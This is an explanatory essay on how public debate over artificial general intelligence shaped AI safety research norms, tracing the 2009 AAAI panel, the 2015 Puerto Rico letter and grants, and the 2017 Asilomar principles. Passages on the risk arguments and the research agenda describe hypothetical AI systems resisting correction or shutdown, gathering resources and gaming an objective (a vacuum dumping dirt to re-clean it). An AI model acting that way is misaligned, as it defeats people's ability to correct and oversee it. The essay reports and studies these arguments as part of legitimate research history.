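# How public debate on artificial general intelligence shapes research norms and public opinion on AI risk

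## What the public debate on AGI consists of and how its effects can be traced

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is artificial intelligence (AI) that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people. Researchers, philosophers, company executives and their critics have argued in public for decades about whether anyone can build it and whether it would endanger humanity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, lists Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener among the founders of computing who feared that machines might escape human control. The wider public joined the debate much later. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) dates this change to November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could try, and AI suddenly became an urgent social question.

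Some people think the public debate on AGI made a fringe subject respectable among scientists. Others think it frightened the public, enriched AI companies or distracted lawmakers from existing harms. Testing these causal claims requires some agreement on terms and some idea of what would count as evidence.

### The terms

There is no agreed definition of AGI. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as AI that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard. It divides human cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, such as reading and long-term memory, and scores systems on tests adapted from those that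 psychologists use on people. GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, scored 57 per cent overall and zero for storing new memories. A system with that weakness might still meet OpenAI's definition if employers found ways to work around the weakness.

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) that more testing will not remove differences over what counts as AGI. Calling behaviour "intelligent" both describes and praises it, they argue, so whoever defines AGI also decides which abilities are worth having. A definition based on economic value, for instance, treats other work as worth less. A 2023 dispute fits their argument. A research team claimed to have seen "sparks" of AGI in an early version of an advanced model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), people largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether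 it counted as AGI. Two survey respondents who both say AGI is near may therefore be making different predictions.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. The philosopher David Chalmers has compared the gap in intelligence between such a system and people to the gap between people and a mouse.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose original definition, in *Existential Risks*, covers any outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), a research centre at Oxford, advised that "extinction risk" is sometimes the better phrase because everyone understands it, although it leaves out existential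 disasters that people survive. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that writers on both sides switched between "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" without saying whether they meant different things, though most had extinction in mind.

A research norm is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, about what researchers should study, publish, disclose or avoid. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a written example, sets out the safety problems that its contributors think the field should work on, including how to assess the risk of losing control of AI systems. Unwritten norms are harder to observe and to date. One might be the sense among doctoral students that a thesis on human extinction would harm their prospects.

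### The main positions

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument of those who fear a loss of control roughly as follows. People find it hard to state exactly what they want a machine to do, as King Midas found when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. Whatever goal a system ends up with, it will serve that goal better if it keeps running, gathers resources and prevents anyone from changing the goal, so a capable system will tend towards all three. A system that is good at designing AI could also improve itself repeatedly until it far exceeded human ability. By the time its makers noticed that its goal was not the one they had meant, it would have a reason to resist correction and the means to succeed. Bostrom and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio have written well-known versions of this argument. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy goes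 further and compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine.

Skeptics doubt different parts of the case for AGI risk. The computer scientist Yann LeCun expects AI to develop gradually and countermeasures to appear as they have for earlier technologies. He thinks personal AI assistants will block manipulative AI much as filters block spam. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, describing it as a tool that may transform society but that people can and should keep under control. The philosopher Daniel Dennett granted that conscious AI was possible in principle, but compared such projects to a bridge across the Atlantic, which is possible but which nobody will build. Chalmers said in 2019 that superintelligence deserved worry but would not arrive within fifty years.

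Another group of critics objects to the debate itself, arguing that talk of extinction draws attention and money from harms that AI already causes. Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI researcher, has called such talk a diversion by the same people who put money into AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch points to misinformation, biased training data and the erosion of privacy as the problems that need work. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states a milder preference for an ethics of the "small" problems of actual systems over the "big ethics" of existential risk. Unlike the other two positions, this one is mainly a claim about how the debate affects people and institutions, so researchers can test it now, whereas the dispute over superintelligence is largely about machines that nobody has built.

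Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break down interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers, into conclusions and the premises behind them. They compared more than 9,000 pairs of one optimistic and one pessimistic conclusion about existential risk, and classed 82 per cent as contradictory. The guests differed mostly over forecasts and causes, such as how fast AI's abilities will grow and whether people can recover from a failure, and rarely over present facts. The guests of a single podcast are a narrow sample, and two human coders checked the results for only thirty speakers. If the pattern holds more widely, agreement on what today's systems can do will not by itself end the disagreement.

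### Where the debate takes place

Who speaks and who listens depends on the setting. A closed expert panel consists of invited researchers, sometimes with lawyers, philosophers or company staff, who can voice tentative ideas because no reporters are present. The 2009 and 2015 expert meetings on the future of AI were of this type. A staged debate, such as the 2023 Munk Debate in Toronto, needs well-known speakers who argue well, usually academics, and a paying audience that votes before and after. A public talk needs only one speaker, and nobody is obliged to respond.

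Written forms reach a wider audience. An advocacy organisation typically drafts an open letter, keeps it short enough for many people to accept, and gathers signatures. Technology executives, academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Popular books come mostly from scholars; the usual examples are Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and the physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*. The head of an AI laboratory who publishes an essay is in a more unusual position, having inside knowledge, a commercial stake in the subject, and the power to act on the essay's advice.

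One series of events shows how the forms of public debate overlap. In April 2016 the literary agent John Brockman held a dinner in London for Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI laboratory DeepMind, and a group that included a physicist, a novelist and a musician. A conference in Connecticut followed that September, and then a book of essays, *Possible Minds*. In March 2019 more than 1,200 people came to a hall in Brooklyn to hear Chalmers and Dennett discuss whether superintelligence is impossible. Brockman (2019) published the transcript in *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, along with a video and a podcast. Dennett remarked early on that the evening was supposed to be a debate but that he disagreed with almost nothing Chalmers had said. They did disagree about whether people would keep AI as a tool or whether commercial and military pressure would push them to let it act alone. Anyone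 tracing the effects of this series has to decide whether to measure those of the dinner, the book or the evening in Brooklyn.

### The paths of influence

Participants in an event may change their minds, or they may only discover that respected colleagues share a worry they had kept to themselves. Social scientists call it pluralistic ignorance when many people privately hold a view but wrongly think that few others do. Where it exists, one frank meeting can change what people are willing to say without changing what they believe.

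Participants in the debate also review papers, organise workshops, supervise students and sit on the committees that write conference rules. If the debate changes their minds, they can turn their new views into research norms through this work. They also talk to funders. A philanthropist who has read a book or attended a meeting on AGI may pay for a research centre, whose jobs then draw in people who would otherwise have worked on something else.

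The debate also has effects through the press and its audience. Few readers can judge the technical argument, so many base their opinions on elite cues, which are signals from trusted or prominent people. Coverage can also raise the salience of AI, meaning how much people think about it, without changing the answers they would give a pollster. Public opinion in turn reaches lawmakers, who read polls, and laboratories, which have to think about regulation, customers and recruits.

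Public debate may influence lawmakers more on AI than on older subjects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers must choose between acting before good evidence exists and waiting while a danger grows. Public argument can sway a decision more when measurement cannot settle it. Rehak holds that the stories people tell about AI shape its design, use and regulation. That is plausible, but his method, a critical reading of those stories, cannot measure how much any one of them changed a law or a product.

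### What would show that debate caused a change

A poll might find more people worried about AI a month after two famous scientists debate its dangers on television. If a company released a powerful new model in the same month, the debate may have raised concern, or people may have tried the model and drawn their own conclusions. The model may even have caused both the debate and the concern, if the broadcaster scheduled the debate because everyone was already talking about AI. Brockman, for example, told his Brooklyn audience that AI had bored him since the 1980s and that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, had revived his interest. By his own account, an advance in the technology led to the dinner, the book and the debate.

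Timing is the easiest evidence to gather. The broadcast of a debate cannot have started a rise in concern that began before it aired. If concern rose afterwards, the debate may have caused it, but so may other events that month. Frequent polls help narrow the possible causes, as does a comparison with a country where people could use the new model but saw no debate.

The same difficulty arises in the current dispute over whether talk of existential risk feeds investment in AI. Critics of such talk, among them the editors of *Nature* in 2023, have argued that it does. Swoboda and colleagues accept that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to 25.2 billion dollars, but argue that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. In their account, the product attracted the money, and the faster development then raised the fears. One of the team works at the Future of Life Institute, which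 campaigns on existential risk, though that does not make the argument wrong. Being simpler does not make the explanation correct either, and both ChatGPT and talk of existential risk could have contributed to the growth.

Participants' own accounts can explain why they acted, which dates cannot. When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google in 2023, he said that he wanted to speak freely about the dangers. His statement is good evidence of why he resigned. Such accounts are weaker evidence of what would have happened otherwise, because people forget, tidy up their stories, and tend to attribute their actions to arguments rather than to salary or fashion. Koçak and colleagues caution that the reasoning their podcast guests express may not be the reasoning that led them to their opinions, and the same applies to memoirs and interviews.

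A before-and-after survey asks the same people the same questions before and after an event. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) uses this basic design to study human-like descriptions of AI. Its participants answered questions about loss of human control in both surveys, with the same response options. If a debate audience is surveyed twice in one evening, the release of a new model is unlikely to explain a change in their answers. But people who buy tickets to hear about AI and extinction are not typical of the public, and their new answers may not last the week. Without a comparison group, researchers also cannot tell how many people would have changed their answers simply because they were asked twice.

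Randomised experiments deal with rival causes most directly. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four texts. (P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe.) Three were warnings, by Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article on AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Because the assignment was random, a new model released that week would affect all four groups alike, and any difference between groups larger than chance would produce must come from the texts. In the imaginary case, a researcher could show the broadcast to half of a random sample and a cookery programme to the rest.

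But the experiment would then measure the effect of watching one broadcast on request, whereas people normally choose what to watch, hear replies, talk to friends and forget. It would also measure only individuals. The social scientists Hoes and Gilardi found that stories of existential risk raised people's concern about catastrophe without lowering their concern about present harms, which counts against the simplest version of the distraction argument. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this result does not show whether the same stories redirect funding, expertise or regulators' attention. Researchers cannot randomly assign parliaments and foundations to hear about extinction, so evidence of effects on institutions has to come from dates, documents and interviews, and from checking each rival explanation.

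## How AGI risk became an accepted subject within AI research, 2009 to 2015

In August 2009 a panel of leading AI researchers doubted that people would lose control of intelligent machines on any large scale, and suggested that scientists explain this to the public. In 2015 the panel's two chairs helped write an open letter calling for research to ensure that AI systems do what people want, and the agenda behind the letter covered superintelligent machines. The organisers of the conference that produced the letter credit the conference with much of this change, but one of the two chairs gave a different explanation in a talk there.

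### The AAAI panel of 2008–2009

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, set up its Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures in 2008. Eric Horvitz, the society's president and a researcher at Microsoft, chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 members, all established researchers, including the roboticist Sebastian Thrun and the machine learning specialist Andrew Ng. After several months of emails and phone calls, 19 of them met for two days in February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast.

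The study was prompted by public talk of a "singularity", a moment when machines outthink people and change becomes too fast to predict. The idea draws on the runaway self-improvement that I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. By 2009 the inventor Ray Kurzweil had written a popular book about the singularity, and a film was on its way. Horvitz said in The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) that sooner or later the field would have had to make "some sort of statement or assessment". He compared the technologists' ideas to the Rapture, the Christian belief that God will take the faithful up to heaven. In its instructions to the panel, the society named Good and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, and asked members to respond to fears of losing control. The public debate had therefore put the subject on the society's agenda before most of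 its leading members took the danger seriously.

*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the interim report by Horvitz and Selman (2009), recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control. The group that studied these fears suggested telling people outside the field that such outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention to nearer problems. Neither Kurzweil nor Vinge sat on the panel. The chairs noted that AI researchers found progress somewhat disappointing. They had picked Asilomar for the meeting partly because molecular biologists met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of altering genes. But they warned against taking the comparison far, because the biologists had met during a moratorium on some of their own experiments, and the AI researchers saw nothing so urgent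 in their field.

The panel still wanted more research on some of the questions that worried the public. Members agreed that better methods for understanding and verifying what complex systems might do would be valuable, to avoid surprises. Some wanted a more precise definition of "intelligence explosion" so that technical work could show how likely each version was. Members who looked at near-term problems recommended work on privacy, on machines that can explain their reasoning, and on defences against criminals who might build AI into computer viruses, though the chairs knew of no such crime yet. Those who looked at law and ethics discussed who would be liable when an autonomous system caused harm, and how people would react to a machine that displayed feelings it did not have.

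The phrase "overall skepticism" covered some disagreement. In July 2009 the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2009), in *The Singularity*, relayed the views of David McAllester, who had chaired the group on pace and control. McAllester thought computers would definitely outthink people one day, perhaps within a couple of decades, once one could repeatedly improve itself. Readers could not have known from the interim report that he held this view. Another member, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, told The New York Times that the meeting had changed his thinking and made him want to speak out more, but the issue he singled out was the large amount of data that companies and others collect about people's private lives.

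The attempt at reassurance did not go well. Several members presented the panel's work to colleagues at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), in a session announced in IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures*. The wider public got a front-page newspaper article with a headline about scientists' worry that machines might outsmart man. Further down, the article mentioned that the researchers generally discounted the idea of superintelligence.

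The panel almost certainly never published a final report, though The New York Times expected one before the end of 2009. *The Singularity Hypothesis* (2012), a collection of essays, reprinted the interim report as *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* in a part titled "Skepticism", still with the sentence saying that the final report had not come out. In 2026 AAAI's page on the panel offers the interim report, some slides and the newspaper article. The panel advised scientists to share their reasons for comfort but never set those reasons out at length. In a comment printed with the reprint, the engineer Itamar Arel thought that the report mainly reflected disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough, and he warned that dismissing human-level AI might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

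The panel's one lasting result was a hundred-year study of AI. Horvitz thought the panel's questions needed far longer than a year, so in early 2014 he proposed the study to Stanford University, which accepted in June. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) listed loss of control among the topics and asked what research would help people understand a dangerous superintelligence. He still hoped that such research might calm people by showing that the feared outcomes could not happen, and he worried that premature anxiety might slow or stop useful work. Skeptics could fund research into a fear they expected to prove unfounded, which made it easier for them to accept the subject.

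### The warnings of 2014

AI researchers were also discussing the subject among themselves before it became front-page news again. In August 2013 Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, chaired a session at the same international conference on what would happen if the field succeeded. Bryson (2013), in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, described about 45 minutes of "intense but cordial" discussion. Some of the field's best-known figures, including Thrun and a former AAAI president, spoke alongside a fellow of the Future of Humanity Institute. Nick Bostrom directed the institute, which was devoted to existential risk.

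The wave of public warnings began on 1 May 2014 with a newspaper article timed to the release of *Transcendence*, a film about a superintelligent machine. According to the University of Nottingham, the article's four signatories included Russell, the cosmologist Stephen Hawking and the physicist Max Tegmark. They argued that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake in history". That summer Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence*, which argues that people might lose control of a superintelligent machine. Elon Musk, head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended the book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". In *Apocalypse A.I.*, Shermer quotes both remarks and a similar one from Bill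 Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft.

By December 2014 the media were "buzzing", according to the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). Coverage continued the following May, when *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away* (Markoff, 2015) contrasted the alarm of Musk, Hawking and Gates with the clumsiness of real robots.

It is unclear how much any of this influenced AI researchers. In *Exploring expanding expertise*, Galanos (2019) calls people like Hawking and Musk "expanding experts", authorities in one field who make claims about another. He traces the influence of their statements on government policy documents in Britain, the United States and the European Union, and finds few AI experts in the debate. That is evidence about governments and the press, and a cosmologist's warning could just as easily have irritated AI researchers, as talk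 of the singularity had in 2009. Russell's signature on the May article made it harder to dismiss, since many potential critics had learned or taught from his textbook.

### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark and others had founded in 2014, held a conference for about 80 people in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) includes the programme.

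The organisers first recruited prominent insiders. Their scientific committee included Russell, the three founders of DeepMind, Google's director of research, and the president of the body that runs the international conference. Horvitz and Selman were also on it, and the official photograph shows four other members of the 2009 panel. But the organisers also invited the sort of people whom the AAAI had discussed in their absence. They asked participants to leave questions about machines' goals until the second afternoon, after sessions on jobs and on how engineers might build human-level AI. That afternoon Selman, Bostrom, Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who helped pay for the conference, spoke in a session titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Vinge, Shane Legg of DeepMind and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had warned about superintelligence for years, joined the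 discussion afterwards.

The organisers also kept the discussion private. They admitted no journalists and barred participants from passing on one another's remarks without permission. This probably helped people speak freely, but it cannot explain why the two meetings ended so differently, because the 2009 meeting was private too. Because of this privacy, the surviving records are mostly slides and official statements, which show little about who changed whose mind.

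The shared text was modest. AAAI's magazine later printed it as a letter from Russell, Dietterich, Horvitz and colleagues (2015), titled *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. It praises the field's progress, suggests that AI might help end disease and poverty, and recommends research on making systems "robust and beneficial". It does not mention extinction or superintelligence. Hardly any engineer would oppose its firmest demand, that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

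The more unusual material is in the agenda attached to the letter. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, its published version, begin with such familiar problems as lost jobs and liability for self-driving cars. They then divide the technical work into four parts:

- Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements.
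- Validity means making sure that a system which meets those requirements does not behave badly anyway. A robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, for instance, can empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt again.
- Security means keeping attackers from manipulating the system.
- Control means keeping people able to correct a system once it is running.

The second half of the agenda covers the same four parts for machines that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. In the part on control, the problem becomes a system that avoids shutdown because it could not otherwise finish its task. A specialist in verification could see superintelligence as a harder case of a problem she already worked on. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark compared the research to home insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is improbable, so she could accept their case without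 believing that such machines were near or even likely. They also recalled that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the chain reaction.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark also presented the agenda as a continuation of the AAAI panel, and quoted its interim report at length. The quotation includes the panel's skepticism about an intelligence explosion and its call for more research, but replaces its skepticism about large-scale loss of control with an ellipsis and omits its advice to reassure the public. The agenda thus used a report written largely to calm people as a precedent for studying what had alarmed them. Even so, some people called the new agenda "anti-AI", a label the three rejected.

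More than 8,000 people eventually signed the letter. In *2015*, the institute's review of its year, Conn (2015) says that few AI researchers were thinking about safety before the conference but that "essentially everyone" there had signed by the end. Someone could sign this letter while thinking that superintelligence was centuries away, so the signatures show that researchers accepted the subject as legitimate, but not how many feared a catastrophe. That may have been enough to make the subject respectable, since a doctoral student who wanted to work on control could now point to a list of famous people who had called such work timely.

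At the end of the conference Musk announced a gift of 10 million dollars for research in line with the agenda. The institute invited proposals, received nearly 300, and in July awarded about 7 million dollars to 37 projects. About 1.2 million of this came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that described the round as the first to seek out mainstream academic work on AI safety. Grants involve researchers more than signing a letter does, because they pay for students' time and for papers that other researchers then have to review. Two members of the 2009 panel, Manuela Veloso and Thomas Dietterich, received grants. Veloso's project was on making AI systems explain their decisions, which the panel had recommended six years earlier.

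### Selman's explanation

Selman gave a rival account in *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides from the session on that subject. He recalled that in 2009 the panel saw a need for careful study but no great urgency, and that warnings from outside the field had seemed alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Five years later, he said, a "good fraction" of AI researchers felt differently. He attributed the change to a series of events, most importantly machine perception "starting to work (finally!)" after more than fifty years.

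Selman said perception mattered so much because researchers had developed methods for planning, search and reasoning on the assumption that something else would give the machine a description of its surroundings. For decades nothing could. His example was Stanley, Thrun's self-driving car of 2005, which he said drove around "blind". Once systems could see and hear, engineers could connect the older methods to the real world, so one advance could lead to many others. He credited the progress in perception to neural networks, an idea from the 1980s that needed far more data and computing power than anyone then had, and added that the field had not predicted their success. He also mentioned spending by companies such as Google and Facebook, but not Bostrom's book or Hawking's and Musk's remarks.

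Selman was well placed to judge, because he had chaired the first meeting and helped organise the second. The timing also supports his account. He described a change that had already happened when the participants arrived, so the conference cannot have caused it. The 2013 session and Horvitz's approach to Stanford in early 2014 also came before the best-known warnings. But Selman cited no survey, and "a good fraction" is vague.

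His explanation has a larger gap. Working perception gives researchers a reason to think that human-level AI is closer, but no reason to think that it would be dangerous. The references in the research agenda show that the arguments for danger came from the debate that the 2009 panel had been so skeptical of. When Russell, Dewey and Tegmark explain why a capable system might avoid shutdown or gather resources, they cite Bostrom and a talk from the 2007 Singularity Summit. They also cite *Superintelligence* repeatedly, and Good and Vinge on self-improving machines.

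Technical progress therefore probably made researchers ready to listen by 2014, while the earlier public debate supplied the arguments they heard. The Puerto Rico conference gave them a letter to sign and a fund to which they could apply. Its separate effect is hard to isolate because it differed from the 2009 meeting in several ways. It included people who were worried about AI risk, had a rich donor, and followed six more years of progress in AI. Nobody knows what the 2009 panel would have done with 10 million dollars, or whether the Puerto Rico letter would have found signatories before the advances in computer vision.

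Selman also said in his slides that more researchers thought human-level AI was coming, but that they had reached no consensus on what to do about it. He thought the field might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones but would struggle to restrict the underlying technology, which self-driving cars and trading systems also need. He considered building safeguards into AI systems more promising, and presented this as a source of interesting research problems.

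### What the grants produced

Most of what is known about the grants comes from the people who gave them. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reported that, after a year and a half, grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or attended 87 workshops. The Future of Life Institute supplied these figures, and its staff reviewed the assessment before publication. The counts are weak evidence of quality, and workshops that grantees only attended might well have taken place without the money.

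Open Philanthropy's own judgement was mixed. Its program officer thought four of the 37 projects were especially likely to help the field grow, and that another nine were promising and would probably not have happened otherwise. But eight grants had gone to people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and they might have done similar work anyway. The same was true of at least some of the six projects on policy and strategy. Open Philanthropy had also become more concerned about researchers relabelling their existing work as safety research without changing it. This was predictable, because the agenda was worded so broadly that a verification specialist could sign the letter and apply for the money without changing what she did.

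The grants were also small. Many projects ran for three years on about 60,000 dollars a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected one graduate student to cost. Reviewers had told finalists that proposals under 100,000 dollars had a better chance, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew. Open Philanthropy suspected that this partly explained why few of the winners worked on deep learning, the technique behind the advances that had impressed Selman.

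The letter may have mattered more than the papers. Open Philanthropy reported that, as it understood events, a program director at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic research, contacted Russell partly because of the letter. Russell then argued for language similar to the letter's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. This is the clearest known case of the letter reaching a public funder. Open Philanthropy also wondered whether the interest around the grants had contributed to an explainable AI program at DARPA, the American military's research agency, but it had no specific evidence of a connection.

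The subject also became more visible at the field's conferences. Within weeks of the Puerto Rico meeting, Russell spoke to about 500 people about the long-term future of AI at the AAAI's annual conference. In December 2015, a symposium at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, included a panel on long-term research priorities. One of the grants supported a workshop at another such conference in 2016. That year Open Philanthropy gave 5.5 million dollars to a new centre at Berkeley led by Russell, its largest grant in the field so far according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. This was over three-quarters of what the 37 projects had received in total.

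Many researchers remained unconvinced that superintelligence was a threat. Oren Etzioni, who had served on the 2009 panel, later surveyed AI researchers and argued that the results refuted the surveys in Bostrom's book. A reply in MIT Technology Review, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that the book was influential because it explained the danger clearly, and that Etzioni had not addressed this explanation.

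## How conferences and public exchanges produce research norms

The 2015 Puerto Rico letter helped make safety research respectable, but it set no rules for researchers or companies. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico conference, tried to get the field to agree on some. It invited well over a hundred people to Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where the AAAI panel had met in 2009. They produced 23 principles, which nobody had the power to enforce. Conferences and laboratories have since adopted more demanding norms and then loosened or replaced several of them.

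### Writing the Asilomar principles

According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers of the Asilomar conference read existing reports on AI's opportunities and threats, collected the opinions in them into a long list, and merged those that overlapped. They then surveyed the people they had invited, who suggested changes and further principles, and brought a heavily revised list to the conference. Small groups discussed it there and wrote new principles, better wordings and, in several cases, rival versions of the same principle. Finally, the organisers asked all the participants which versions they supported, and kept only the principles that had the support of at least 90 per cent.

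Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), an attending blogger's account, describes most of the proposals as "generic platitudes". The participants debated them over lunch. Some rolled their eyes at the project, while others became very invested in it. The blogger's girlfriend told him that other tables "did everything short of come to blows".

A 90 per cent threshold gives a small minority a veto. Among 100 voters, a proposal needs 90 votes, so any 11 can block it. Suppose a proposal would require companies to publish their safety tests before releasing a system, and 15 of the voters work for companies that would refuse. The proposal gets at most 85 votes and fails. A weaker version, saying that developers should foster a culture of openness, might get all 100 votes because nobody could prove that a company had broken it. People who want the strict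 version will usually accept the weak one too, but not vice versa, so the weaker wording nearly always does better. The principle on this subject that passed at Asilomar reads "A culture of cooperation, trust, and transparency should be fostered" among researchers and developers.

The threshold also shows less agreement than it seems to. If 10 of 100 voters opposed each of the 23 principles, there would be 230 objections, enough for every voter to reject two. All 23 principles could therefore pass even if no voter supported the whole list.

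In the final text of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), only three of the 23 principles contain the word "must", and each leaves the difficult part open. Uses of personal data must not "unreasonably" curtail liberty. People must plan for catastrophic or existential risks in a way "commensurate with their expected impact". Systems that improve or copy themselves must be subject to "strict" safety measures, which the principle does not describe. In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), the philosopher Patrick Lin, who attended the conference and signed the principles, said he did not know how to interpret "commensurate". People would do almost nothing about an extremely unlikely disaster that would affect everyone if they looked at its probability, but almost anything if they looked at the damage.

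Signatories could support the same sentence for opposite reasons. Principle 19 advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with it but was bothered by what he saw as a hint that superhuman AI was coming very soon. He thought this distracted people from job losses and terrorism. Roman Yampolskiy took the same principle to mean that researchers should assume AI will become as capable as possible. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the institute, thought this room for interpretation was useful at an early stage. He told Gizmodo that he hoped people would interpret the first principle, on "beneficial intelligence", in many ways.

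The list was vague, but it went further than the Puerto Rico letter, which mentioned neither extinction nor superintelligence. Five of the 23 principles concern "longer-term issues", including existential risk, self-improving systems and superintelligence. At least 90% of the group, which included several public skeptics, accepted each of these principles.

### The superintelligence panel

The conference's best-known event, a panel called "Superintelligence: Science or Fiction?", probably had little to do with the wording of the principles. It took place on the afternoon of 7 January, and the nine panellists were Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell, Bart Selman, David Chalmers, Demis Hassabis, Jaan Tallinn, Ray Kurzweil and the writer Sam Harris. Max Tegmark moderated, according to the *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (Future of Life Institute, 2017). According to the programme published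 in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), the panellists were to discuss what was likely to happen if people succeeded in building human-level AGI and what they would like to happen.

Tegmark began with quicker questions. Marketing AI Institute's *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think*, a company blog with the fullest account of the answers, reports that all nine panelists thought superintelligence was possible. When Tegmark asked whether it would happen, offering the choices "yes", "no" and "it's complicated", everyone said yes except Bostrom, who said "probably", and Musk, who was joking. The Next Web's *Stephen Hawking thinks AI will cure disease if it doesn't kill us* (2017) counts all nine as saying yes. Harris added that only a catastrophe or something equally disruptive would prevent superintelligence.

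They disagreed about how quickly superintelligence would follow human-level AI. Several expected it to take years, while others, including Musk, expected days. Selman thought AI would exceed people in some areas well before others, which makes it hard to say exactly when it reaches human level. Lin recalled Kurzweil and Harris saying that people could still misuse even a perfectly safe AI.

The organisers wrote the draft before the conference, so the panel could not have shaped it. According to the programme, the small-group sessions were in the early afternoon of 6 and 7 January, and the panel came after the second session. The panel may have influenced the final survey, if that came later, but by then participants could only choose among existing versions.

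The panel was also not a representative sample of expert opinion. Its nine members did not include Yann LeCun or Oren Etzioni, both skeptical of the danger, though both had been on a panel about human-level AI that same morning. They did include Musk and Tallinn, who had helped pay for the conference. The Next Web nevertheless wrote that there no longer seemed to be a debate about whether computers would become more intelligent than people, only about when. The institute put the panel on YouTube, and it probably influenced the public's impression of what experts believe more than it influenced the rules those experts adopted.

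The conference may have affected its participants more through what they learned about one another. Slate Star Codex describes a popular talk on "breaking the taboo" against safety research. The speaker told of a postdoctoral researcher who studied the subject in secret for fear of his professor, then found out that the professor was secretly studying it too. The story is an example of pluralistic ignorance, though it is third-hand and names no one. By the blogger's account, the organisers made attendance easy to defend by placing an afternoon on superintelligence among sessions on jobs, weapons and biased algorithms. Prominent researchers then saw one another applaud a call to end the taboo. The blogger thought that this created common knowledge of agreement "not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". If he was right, some participants left overestimating how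 much their colleagues agreed.

### What the principles changed

More than 1,500 people had signed the Asilomar AI Principles by the end of January 2017, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017). The number of signatories eventually passed 5,700. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) analyses a resolution that would declare the legislature's support for all 23 principles as guiding values for AI development and policy. The resolution would add to the principles' prestige but would not create any duties.

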